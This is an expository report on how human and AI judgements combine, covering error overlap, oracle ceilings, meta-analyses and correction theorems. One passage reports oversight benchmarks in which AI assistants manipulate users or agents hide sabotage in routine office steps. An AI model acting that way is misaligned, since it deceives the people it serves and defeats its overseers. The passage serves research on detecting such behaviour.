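# When a Person and an AI System Disagree: Second Looks, Overlapping Errors and Team Accuracy

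## Two judgements on one case and how the team is scored

Doctors, fact-checkers, content moderators and judges now decide many cases that an AI system has also assessed. Researchers study how to combine the two assessments into one decision, and how to tell whether that decision is better than the one the person or the AI system would have made alone. Most of the difficulty is in the cases where the person and the AI system disagree.

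A dermatologist examines a mole and judges it harmless, but an AI system classifies a photograph of it as malignant. Exactly one of them is right. A biopsy would show which, but a clinic can't biopsy every mole. The dermatologist can keep her answer, adopt the AI's, or examine the mole again because of the disagreement, which is called a *second look*. The clinic can also ask a colleague who has seen neither answer (a *tie-breaker*), or have one or more people who see both answers decide the case (*arbitration*).

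Which of these courses is open depends on how the clinic arranged the work beforehand, and in particular on who saw what before answering.

### Who sees what, and when

In the simplest arrangement, the dermatologist sees the mole and the AI's answer together and then decides. She never gives an *initial judgement*, an answer made before seeing the AI's. If the AI's answer is "malignant" and her *final decision*, the one the clinic acts on, is "harmless", the clinic can see that she overrode the advice. If her final decision is also "malignant", the clinic can't tell whether she thought so anyway or thought the mole harmless until she saw the AI's answer. The clinic therefore has no record of disagreements in which she gave way.

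Suppose instead that she writes down her initial judgement before the AI's answer appears. Every disagreement is then on record, along with her response to it. Once the true diagnosis is known, an analyst can count how often the advice led her to change a wrong answer to a right one, and how often it led her to change a right answer to a wrong one.

In a third arrangement, the dermatologist and the AI system each judge the mole without seeing the other's answer, and someone compares the answers afterwards. This also reveals disagreements, but the clinic, rather than the dermatologist, decides what happens to a disputed mole. It can return the case to her or pass it to a colleague, and it never has to tell her the AI system's answer.

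The clinical evidence gives some reason to doubt that a clinic should always collect a clinician's judgement before showing the AI output. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Their abstract, reposted on a health-information forum as HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reports larger benefits when clinicians reviewed the case and the AI output together than when they judged the case first and then saw the output. But larger overall benefits do not show that clinicians handled disagreements better. If the AI systems were mostly more accurate than the clinicians, any arrangement that led clinicians to follow the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they could tell good advice from bad. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

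### Accuracy, and two ways for a team to do well

Scoring any of these arrangements requires a *ground truth*, the answer that counts as correct for each case. For a mole, it is usually what a pathologist finds in the tissue. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which an answer matches the ground truth. *Sensitivity* is the share of malignant moles called malignant, and *specificity* is the share of harmless moles called harmless.

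The three measures can rank the same two approaches differently. If 100 of 1,000 moles are malignant, a dermatologist who finds 80 of the cancers and clears 810 of the 900 harmless moles has an accuracy of 89%. Calling every mole harmless would be 90% accurate but miss every cancer. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as one error each, though patients would consider the missed cancer worse.

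The table adds an AI system and two possible teams, all with invented figures.

| Who decides | Cancers found (of 100) | Harmless moles cleared (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist alone | 80 | 810 | 80% | 90% | 89.0% |
| AI system alone | 90 | 828 | 90% | 92% | 91.8% |
| Team A | 85 | 819 | 85% | 91% | 90.4% |
| Team B | 93 | 846 | 93% | 94% | 93.9% |

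Team A is more accurate than the dermatologist alone. That is *augmentation*. It is less accurate than the AI system alone, and the clinic would have found five more cancers, with fewer false alarms, by letting the AI decide. Team B beats both parties, which is *complementarity*; some researchers call it synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

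L(team) < min{ L(person), L(AI) },

where L measures the error each one makes on the same set of cases. If L is simply the error rate, Team B's 6.1% is below the smaller of 11% and 8.2%, and Team A's 9.6% is not.

Augmentation is a weak test when the AI is the stronger party. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that a person could then pass it by always following the AI's advice, which raises the question of what the person is for. Team A's result requires even less. Suppose the clinic accepted the shared answer whenever the dermatologist and the AI agreed, and tossed a coin whenever they disagreed. With two possible answers per case, its expected accuracy would be 90.4%, midway between 89.0% and 91.8%, which is enough for augmentation.

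Augmentation is still a useful measure where law or ethics rules out full automation, because a person will decide regardless and the practical question is whether the AI helps that person. Complementarity does not guarantee good decisions. Ferrario and colleagues note that a poor judge and a poor AI system can achieve it by being somewhat less bad together. One can also establish complementarity only after the ground truth is known, so the dermatologist cannot use it to decide what to do about the mole in front of her. Ferrario and colleagues also define complementarity for a fixed *protocol*, the rules by which the person consults the AI and combines its answer with her own. A dermatologist and an AI system that achieve complementarity when she judges first may not achieve it when she sees the advice from the start.

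Published claims of benefit should therefore be read with some care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 empirical studies, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams. It also found that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, mostly measured short-term task performance, and reported little about what happened to patients.

### What the experiments show on average

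*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. To compare results measured on different scales, the meta-analysis used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's, which does not translate into a fixed number of percentage points.

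Human-AI combinations performed better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever party was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, the experiments showed augmentation but not complementarity. The shortfall was somewhat larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), which include most diagnosis, fact checking and content moderation. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, combinations did better on average than the better party alone, but there were few results and the true average could be zero.

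How well the combination did depended a good deal on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), though people still did much better with the AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%.

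People may make such good use of a weaker AI and such poor use of a stronger one because those who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It is plausible, but the overall accuracies cannot confirm it because they do not show which advice people followed.

The loss against the better party varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI outputs, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The newest evidence, however, suggests that the loss was not fading. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, read and code studies of generative AI. The agents' latest run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations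 again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better party (g = −0.35).

The second of those numbers is less certain. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone; the other studies could detect only augmentation. Removing the outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The 2024 analysis found the same pattern.

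Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, raise a different objection, that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Participants can hardly learn from this when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers in at least some conditions. Results leaned towards complementarity in those conditions (g = 0.12) and away from it in the rest (g = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback while holding everything else constant. The reanalysis gives a reason to doubt that the average shortfall is a fixed fact about people, but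 it does not yet show that feedback removes it.

### Why the average leaves the second look open

These averages don't show whether the dermatologist should look again. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That description covers both a dermatologist who sees the advice at once and one who judges first. The analysis recorded eleven features of each experiment, including the type of task, the type of AI and whether there was an explanation. It did not record whether the person judged the case before seeing the AI's input, so the results can't be separated on that basis.

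A second look after a disagreement can change the answer only in disputed cases, while team accuracy covers all cases. In the example of the 1,000 moles, suppose the dermatologist and the AI system are both wrong on the same 36. Given their separate error counts, they then disagree on 120. If both teams leave the agreed answers alone, Team A gets 60 of the 120 right and Team B gets 95. The entire gap between 90.4% and 93.9% comes from those 120 moles, which readers can't see if a study reports only overall accuracy.

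Finally, the meta-analyses compare a person with AI advice to a person without any. To test the second look, a study would need two groups with the same kind of people, the same AI and the same cases, and would send disputed cases back for re-examination in only one group. It would also have to allow for the possibility that people correct some of their mistakes whenever they look twice, with or without advice. A second look might help in every workflow that the meta-analyses cover, and the average could still be negative if the AI was far enough ahead of the person to begin with. It might also do nothing, and all the gain over the unaided person might come from deferring to a stronger adviser.

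One has to look at the disputed cases to see where the errors are. If the dermatologist and the AI system tend to misjudge the same moles, few of their mistakes will show up as disagreements. When a mistake does show up, it matters who looks again, because the dermatologist who made the first judgement brings her original reasons back to the case and a colleague does not. A clinic cannot re-examine every case, so it must decide which ones to choose, perhaps including some on which the dermatologist and the AI system agree.

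## How far human and AI errors overlap

Finding out how many of a person's mistakes an AI system could catch requires comparing their answers case by case. Suppose they judge the same 1,000 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and neither sees the other's answers. The person is right on 800 cases and the AI on 850. In each case, either both are right, only the person is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. The number of cases in each group can vary without changing either accuracy, as the rows of this table show.

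| | Both right | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 680 | 120 | 170 | 30 |
| High overlap | 750 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

*Error overlap* is the extent to which the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases. In the top row the errors are *independent* because the AI is wrong on 15% of cases whether the person gets them right or wrong, and the two share 30 mistakes. In the bottom row the AI is wrong on half of the cases the person gets wrong and only about 6% of the others.

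When there are only two possible answers, the person and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. A clinic that checked every disagreement would check 290 cases in the top row, including 170 of the person's 200 mistakes. In the bottom row it would check 150 cases, including 100 of her mistakes, and would miss her other 100 because the AI gave the same wrong answer.

### Measuring the overlap

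*Phi* (φ) expresses the overlap as one number. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two lists that mark each case 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. In terms of the four counts,

φ = (both right × both wrong − only person right × only AI right) ÷ √(person right × person wrong × AI right × AI wrong).

In the top row, 680 × 30 and 120 × 170 both equal 20,400, so φ is 0. In the bottom row, φ is (75,000 − 5,000) ÷ 142,829, or about 0.49. A negative φ would mean that the person and the AI system share fewer mistakes than they would by chance.

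φ reaches 1 only if both are wrong on exactly the same cases, which is impossible when one makes more mistakes than the other. In this example it can be no higher than 0.84, when the person is wrong wherever the AI is, and no lower than −0.21, when they never make a mistake together. One should therefore be careful in comparing φ between pairs whose accuracies differ.

The *oracle ceiling* is the accuracy a team would reach if someone who knew the truth picked the right answer whenever either party had given it. Only the "both wrong" cases would remain mistakes, so the ceiling is 97% in the top row and 90% in the bottom row. The AI alone is right in 85% of cases, so choosing between the two answers could add at most 12 percentage points in the top row and 5 in the bottom row.

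These gains come from the 120 and 50 cases in which only the person is right. In general, a perfect choice improves on the better party's score by adding the cases that only the weaker party gets right, which is always the smaller of the two "only one right" cells. The gain therefore can't exceed the better party's error rate. If an AI is right on 98% of cases, a perfect choice can add at most two percentage points.

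The oracle ceiling applies only to choosing between two existing answers, and a person who looks again may find a right answer that neither they nor the AI had given. The ceiling also counts answers that are right by luck. If the AI always said yes and the person always said no, one of them would be right in every case, and the ceiling would be 100% even though neither's answers depended on the case.

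### Why a person and an AI make different mistakes

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) traces differences between human and AI answers to two sources: the information each has and what each can do with it. An AI system that reads chest X-rays has only the image, while a radiologist may also have talked to the patient and read the medical record. Sometimes the AI has more information, as when a driving assistant uses laser sensors whose readings the driver can't see.

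People and AI systems have different abilities even when they have the same information. People can learn a task from a few examples and use what they know about the physical and social world. An AI system can take in far more data and detect smaller variations. They also learn differently. A dermatologist gains experience throughout her career, while an AI system learns from the cases in its training data and changes only when someone updates it. If those data contain few examples of a rare cancer, the system may miss it for reasons that don't affect the dermatologist.

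Hemmer and colleagues tested both sources in experiments. In one, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and the participants also saw a photograph of each house. In the other, participants classified images with one of two AI models, one of which differed more from people in its abilities than the other did. Both sources increased what a team could gain by relying on the more accurate party in each case, and the teams did better than either party alone.

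### Why hard cases produce shared mistakes

Two judges who work separately can't influence each other, but they may still find the same cases hard. Suppose that 750 of the 1,000 cases are easy. The person gets all of them right and the AI gets 25 wrong. On the other 250, the person is wrong 80% of the time and the AI 50% of the time. Their errors within this hard group are independent, since the AI is wrong on half of the cases whether or not the person is, but they still share 100 mistakes. Across all 1,000 cases, the totals match the bottom row of the table exactly, with a φ of 0.49.

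φ therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judges. If a clinic tried out the AI only on the hard cases, it would measure a φ of 0. If it used all 1,000, it would measure 0.49 with the same person and the same AI.

The person in this example does worse on hard cases than a coin toss would. If neither judge were ever more likely to be wrong than right on any case, and they judged separately, one would expect them to share at most 75 mistakes, half of the AI's 150. A larger overlap suggests that some cases, such as a melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole, mislead at least one of them, or that they didn't judge separately.

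### Overlap in three studies

Three studies report enough data to fill in the four cells. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) compared COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, with online workers who judged the same 1,000 defendants. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with lay raters on 952 questions from eight datasets. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared AI models trained on publication records with journal editors and editorial board members. Both groups read short pitches for management research and guessed which of four tiers of journal had published the work.

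| Task | Both right | Only people right | Only AI right | Both wrong | φ | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (1,000 defendants) | 49.0% | 15.9% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 0.29 | 81.1% |
| Diverse questions (952) | about 41% | 8.9% | about 28% | about 22% | about 0.29 | about 78% |
| Research pitches (89) | 27.0% | 14.6% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 0.03 | 77.5% |

The φ values can be calculated from the shares of questions that both the raters and the AI, only the raters, only the AI, or neither got right. For the diverse questions, Xu and colleagues report that only the raters were right on 8.9%. The other three shares follow approximately from the overall accuracies of 49.9% for the raters and 68.9% for the AI.

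COMPAS and the workers shared about 54% of their mistakes. Tan and colleagues' analysis suggests why. Both scores depended mainly on age and the number of prior offences. On these features, the defendants whom both misjudged resembled defendants whom one or both had judged correctly, but their outcomes were different. A second judge who relies on the same two features can do little to correct such mistakes.

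If the raters' and the AI's errors had been independent, only the raters would have been right on about 15.5% of the diverse questions. The actual share was 8.9%. Part of the difference arose because the datasets varied greatly in difficulty. On Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard expert questions, the raters scored 12.5% and the AI 19.3%. On FACTS Search, which contains factual questions, the raters scored 69.4% and the AI 86.7%. Even if errors had been independent within every dataset, these differences in difficulty would have reduced the 15.5% to about 12%. They therefore account for roughly half of the overlap, and the other half arose among questions in the same dataset.

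The experts' and the AI's errors on research pitches were close to independent. With fully independent errors, about 23 pitches would have been judged correctly by both, and the actual number was 24. Gong and colleagues present this as a sign that the experts and the AI hold complementary information. But the experts hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.047. Answers with that much noise won't be strongly correlated with anyone else's.

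### Which cases each party gets wrong

Xu and colleagues read the disputed cases to find out whether the mistakes follow a pattern that a team could use, which the counts don't show. In FACTS Search, only the raters were right on 12 questions, all of which required a single fact that one could look up, such as the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The questions that only the AI answered correctly required several facts in sequence, for example to work out who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. The raters could search the web, but Xu and colleagues describe the AI as having only what it had learned in training. Some of the raters' successes therefore probably reflect better information rather than better judgement.

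Three of the datasets tested whether the judge could recognise deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. In Hidden Agenda, a set of conversations with an AI tutor, the raters caught attempts to manipulate people, such as steering the user towards finding a researcher's email address. The AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as study material. Their mistakes hardly overlapped. In SHADE-Arena, a set of records of AI agents doing office work, the raters noticed the kinds of fraud familiar from everyday life, while the AI noticed sabotage hidden in routine steps, such as a wrong amount in an allocation.

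If these patterns hold, an organisation could send suspected social manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI. But Xu and colleagues found the patterns by reading cases whose answers they already knew, and did not test them on new cases. Most of the other datasets had just 5 to 14 cases that only the raters got right, and descriptions of so few cases can easily fit by accident.

People and AI may also make different mistakes because one is more inclined to say yes. In the reoffending study, the workers correctly identified 68% of those who reoffended and 64% of those who did not. The figures for COMPAS were 62% and 69%. The workers' average risk score was 5.1 out of 10 and COMPAS's was 4.6, and Tan and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending for both. Some of the disagreements may therefore come from the workers being more severe, rather than from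 the workers knowing more about one group and COMPAS about the other.

### How much of the ceiling a team could use

The oracle ceiling can make people look like better partners than they are. The AI was wrong on 33 of the research pitches, and the experts were right on 13 of those. Guessing at random among the four tiers would have got about eight of them right. Random guesses would have put the ceiling at about 72%, compared with 77.5% for the experts and 62.9% for the AI alone. The experts did better than chance, but the 14.6-point gap between the AI's accuracy and the ceiling overstates their contribution.

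The SHADE-Arena results need similar caution. The raters were right on 42.2% of the records and the AI on 57.8%, and they disagreed on about 60%. These figures imply a φ of about −0.2 and an oracle ceiling near 80%, but the raters and the AI could disagree this often without either being good at spotting sabotage, if one leaned towards "suspicious" and the other towards "not suspicious". In the full set, 71 of the 106 records contained successful sabotage, so calling every record suspicious would have been right 67% of the time, more often than either the raters or the AI.

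Researchers who tried to get closer to the ceiling made little progress. In the reoffending study, a perfect choice between COMPAS and the workers would have added almost 16 points. Tan and colleagues trained statistical models on the disputed defendants, using the defendants' details and both scores. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.50. The best model reached 0.60, and a similar model without the COMPAS score reached 0.59. Although COMPAS and the workers often disagreed, the data gave very little indication of which was right.

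Xu and colleagues used confidence to choose between the two answers. Their best rule raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of the roughly 9 available. They had too few questions to have much chance of distinguishing so small a gain from zero. On the deception datasets, the AI's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A team's accuracy depends on whether someone can tell which answer is right when the two disagree, and neither φ nor the ceiling measures that.

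The ceiling can also be too low. Xu and colleagues selected questions on which the AI was least confident, including 11 test questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Neither the raters nor the AI had answered any of these correctly, so the ceiling was 0%. When new raters saw the AI's two likeliest answers with short explanations, their majority answer was right on two of the 11. The sample is tiny, but it shows that people can exceed the ceiling when they reconsider a question instead of choosing between earlier answers.

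### Samples, labels and model versions

In all three studies the "human" answer was a majority vote among several people: 20 workers per defendant, three to five raters per question and about three experts per pitch. A clinic, by contrast, usually has one dermatologist. In the diverse-task study, single raters were right on 43.5% of questions and the majority on 49.9%. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, the ceiling was 53.3% with the majority's answers and 49.7% with single raters' answers. The AI alone scored 37.7% on those questions.

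Most of the people were also not experts. The workers in the reoffending study had little or no experience of criminal justice. Xu and colleagues' raters had practice in evaluating AI models but no specialist knowledge of the subjects, and specialists might have corrected many more of the AI's mistakes on expert questions. The raters could also use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Some of their mistakes may have come from those tools, which would make the measured overlap larger than if people and AI had worked separately.

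Gong and colleagues dropped 31 of their 120 pitches because the expert vote was tied, so their sample is missing some of the most uncertain cases. The AI was right on 17 of the dropped pitches, or 55%, compared with 63% of the pitches they kept. The dropped pitches may have been harder for both the experts and the AI, although 31 are too few to be sure.

A more basic problem is that the ground truth for each research pitch was the tier of the journal that published the work, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge is a proxy for quality. An expert who correctly rates an idea as excellent is counted as wrong if the work appeared in a modest journal. The AI was trained on thousands of examples labelled in the same way, so it learned to predict the tier, while the experts may have been judging the idea. Some of the cases marked "only AI right" may therefore reflect different interpretations of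 the question.

SHADE-Arena counted a record as sabotage only if the agent succeeded, so a rater who noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong. Tan and colleagues mention a different weakness in the reoffending labels, which is that judges' decisions about whom to release affect whose later behaviour can be observed. Changing the labels in any of these studies would move cases between cells even if all the answers stayed the same.

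A different AI could change the tables just as much. Gong and colleagues also tested 11 general-purpose models from early 2026 on the pitches. The models averaged 31.1%, and the best reached 38.8%, compared with the experts' 41.6%. Paired with one of those models, the experts would have been the more accurate side, or close to it. At the other extreme, Xu and colleagues excluded a ninth dataset of short factual questions from their combined results because GPT-5-mini was already right on 98.3% of the test questions. People could have added at most 1.7 points there. COMPAS is an older kind of risk score, and its overlap with people's errors in 2018 is weak evidence about a current language model. A more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct, but one can't tell from its accuracy whether people would notice the ones that remain.

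### Correlated errors in forecasting

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person must believe about errors before she can safely use an AI of uncertain quality. They consider numerical forecasts, such as the probability of an event or the size of an effect in an experiment, which can be too high or too low. Two forecasters' errors are positively correlated if their forecasts tend to be too high on the same questions. They are negatively correlated if one forecast tends to be too high where the other is too low, in which case combining the forecasts cancels some of the error.

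The forecaster in their model knows how accurate she is. She also knows how her forecasts vary with the AI's, because she can ask the AI for as many forecasts as she likes. She doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth, since she would have to wait for the outcomes. She wants to combine the forecasts in a way that is at least as good on average as using her own under every possibility she considers, and better under at least one. Byun and Wilder call this complementarity, but this report calls it augmentation because they compare the combination only with the person alone.

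They prove that she can do this if the AI's forecasts rise and fall with the truth by at least some known amount and the two sets of errors are not positively correlated. She takes the AI's forecast, removes the part she could have predicted from her own, and adds a multiple of the remainder to her forecast. She keeps the multiple small enough that it helps even if the AI is as weak as she thinks possible.

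Positive correlation makes this harder. A safe combination of this kind then exists only if

γ < δ × V.

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together; correlation is covariance scaled to between −1 and 1.) δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that she considers possible, and V is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is error. If δ is 0.4 and half of the variation in her forecasts is error, γ must be below 0.2. If she is a better forecaster and only a tenth is error, γ must be below 0.04. When errors are positively correlated, a good forecaster therefore needs a much lower γ than a poor one to use the AI safely.

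The obstacle is her uncertainty about how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth. If she knew this exactly, she could benefit from any useful information the AI added to her own, even if its errors were positively correlated with hers. A long record of the AI's results on the same kind of question would therefore help, but such a record is hard to get for a new model or task.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict effect sizes. Neither result meets the simple condition of no positive correlation.

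The ForecastBench figure may exaggerate how much human and AI errors overlap. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. The best statistical correction reduced the human error to 0.154, so much of it was systematic. The AI's original error was almost as large. If the correlation comes from the uncorrected forecasts, it could partly reflect shared general miscalibration rather than shared mistakes about particular events.

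Byun and Wilder also tried to get different errors from the models by changing the instructions. They asked the models to predict and correct human mistakes, to argue against the obvious view, to depart from their own first reasoning or from people's stated reasons, or to use only some of the information. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks, falling from 0.22 to −0.34 when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments. Asking the models to correct human errors on ForecastBench raised the correlation to 0.995.

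In the one successful case, the contrarian instructions made the AI's own forecasts less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But the combined forecasts went from under 3% better than the corrected human forecasts to about 6% better. On ForecastBench, the same instructions halved the correlation but hardly changed the combined error. An AI can therefore become slightly more useful as an adviser even when its own forecasts get worse, but changing the instructions did not reliably achieve this. Byun and Wilder suggest training models specifically to add what people lack, but they did not try it.

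## What a disagreement reveals and when settling it raises accuracy

When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. A second look can correct the dermatologist's answer if she is wrong, but if she is right, any change will make her answer wrong. The relative frequency of these two cases depends partly on how accurate each party is.

The AI's right answers consist of the cases that both get right and the cases that only the AI gets right. The person's right answers consist of the cases that both get right and the cases that only she gets right. Subtracting one total from the other removes the shared part and leaves

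only AI right − only person right = AI's accuracy − person's accuracy.

In the running example, the AI is right on 850 of 1,000 cases and the person on 800, so the AI is right in 50 more of their disagreements than the person is, however much their errors overlap. With independent errors, the AI is right in 170 of 290 disagreements (59%) and the person in 120. With high overlap, the AI is right in 100 of 150 (67%) and the person in 50. With the same difference in accuracy, a person and an AI that share more of their mistakes therefore disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two is right in a larger share of the disagreements.

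People and an AI system can be about equally accurate and still disagree often. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 items that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as recognising deceptive answers and unsafe plans. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Only the AI was right on 15.5% and only the raters on 12.7%, which accounts for the 2.8-point gap in accuracy. The gap would have been the same if only the AI had been right on 2.8% of the items and the raters had never been right alone.

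The identity holds for any number of options because it counts only right and wrong answers. With more than two options, however, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose the running example had four options and mistakes fell at random among the three wrong ones. When both were wrong, they would choose different answers two-thirds of the time. In the high-overlap case, about 67 of the 100 shared mistakes would then appear as disagreements. There would be about 217 disagreements instead of 150, and in 31% of them neither answer would be right, so choosing between the two couldn't fix the mistake. If one wrong option is especially tempting, both will choose it more often, and fewer shared mistakes will appear as disagreements.

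### Accuracy after a second look

Suppose the dermatologist records her initial judgement, sees the AI's answer and re-examines only the moles they disagree on. Her *uptake of correct advice* is the share of cases only the AI initially got right in which she switches to its answer. Her *uptake of wrong advice* is the share of cases only she initially got right in which she switches to the AI's answer.

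She starts with her own accuracy, gains the mistakes she corrects and loses the right answers she gives up:

final accuracy = person's accuracy + (only AI right × uptake of correct advice) − (only person right × uptake of wrong advice).

If she adopts half of the correct advice and a fifth of the wrong advice, she gets 800 + 85 − 24 = 861 answers right when her errors and the AI's are independent, and 800 + 50 − 10 = 840 when they overlap heavily. The AI alone gets 850, so she beats it only in the first case. A clinic can also apply the formula to the malignant moles alone to get the team's sensitivity, or to the harmless ones to get its specificity. A second look may improve one and worsen the other.

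To beat the person, the team needs only to gain more than it loses:

only AI right × uptake of correct advice > only person right × uptake of wrong advice.

To beat the AI, it has to pass a different test. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains whenever the dermatologist rightly keeps her answer and loses whenever she wrongly keeps it. The condition is therefore

only person right × (1 − uptake of wrong advice) > only AI right × (1 − uptake of correct advice).

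The table applies both conditions to the running example, for a person who adopts 20% of the wrong advice.

| | Uptake of correct advice needed to beat the person | Uptake of correct advice needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | over 14% | over 44% |
| High overlap | over 10% | over 60% |

When the person and the AI make more of the same errors, it is slightly easier for the team to be more accurate than this person alone, but much harder for it to be more accurate than the AI alone. With high overlap, she can correct the AI in only 50 disputes, and in 100 others she can hold on to a mistake.

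If she adopts correct and wrong advice at the same rate, she has no *discrimination*, meaning she can't tell one from the other. Her final accuracy is then her own accuracy plus that rate times the gap between the AI's accuracy and hers. At a rate of 50% she reaches 82.5%, however much the errors overlap. A higher rate brings her closer to the AI's 85% but never above it.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a similar result for people who see the AI's answer from the start. If they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, their expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's. To beat the AI, they must override more wrong answers than right ones. Someone who overrides a 90%-accurate AI on 20% or more of its answers can't beat it, since at most half of those overrides could be right.

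In a small experiment, a team can score higher than the AI by chance, even if the person can't tell when the AI is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person follows it on 7 cases chosen at random, the team has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person follows it on 95 chosen at random, the chance is 31.4%, because only the five overrides can make the team's score differ from the AI's.

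The second-look formula treats the initial judgements as fixed, but advice that arrives before the person has answered can change which cases they get right. In one of Shi and colleagues' conditions, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet before they answered. They were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. The comparison was observational, so it does not show that the candidates caused the difference. If they did, the assistance reduced what the raters could have contributed in a disagreement.

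### A theorem about who corrects whom

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use this kind of tally in a theorem about yes-or-no decisions. The theorem has three premises. *Agreement* holds if the team keeps any answer the person and the AI share. *Human correction* holds if the AI was wrong in more than half of the disputed cases in which the final decision follows the person. *Algorithmic correction* holds if the person was wrong in more than half of the disputed cases in which the final decision follows the AI.

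If all three premises hold, the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI system alone. Conversely, if agreed answers stand and the team is more accurate than either alone, human correction and algorithmic correction must both hold.

In the proof, agreed answers stand, so the team's decision differs from the AI's only when the team follows the person in a dispute. The team is therefore more accurate than the AI exactly when the AI was wrong in most of those cases, a condition called human correction. Likewise, the team is more accurate than the person exactly when the person was wrong in most of the disputes where the team followed the AI, which is algorithmic correction. These two premises restate the two inequalities of the second-look formula. The theorem does not require independent errors or any minimum accuracy.

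When the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction alone is enough for the team to beat both, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person. Likewise, algorithmic correction alone is enough when the person is more accurate.

The theorem is correct, but we can't use it to predict which teams will succeed. We can check its premises only after learning who was right in the disputed cases, and by then we can calculate the team's accuracy directly. The human correction condition also doesn't require skill in detecting AI errors, since a dermatologist who never changed an answer would satisfy it as long as she was more accurate than the AI.

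Campagner and colleagues also allow for people who change their answer even though the AI agreed with it. For the team to be more accurate than either party alone, its net gain over each party in the disputed cases must exceed any net loss from these changes. If the changes correct more answers than they spoil, they can make up for a small loss in the disputed cases.

### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

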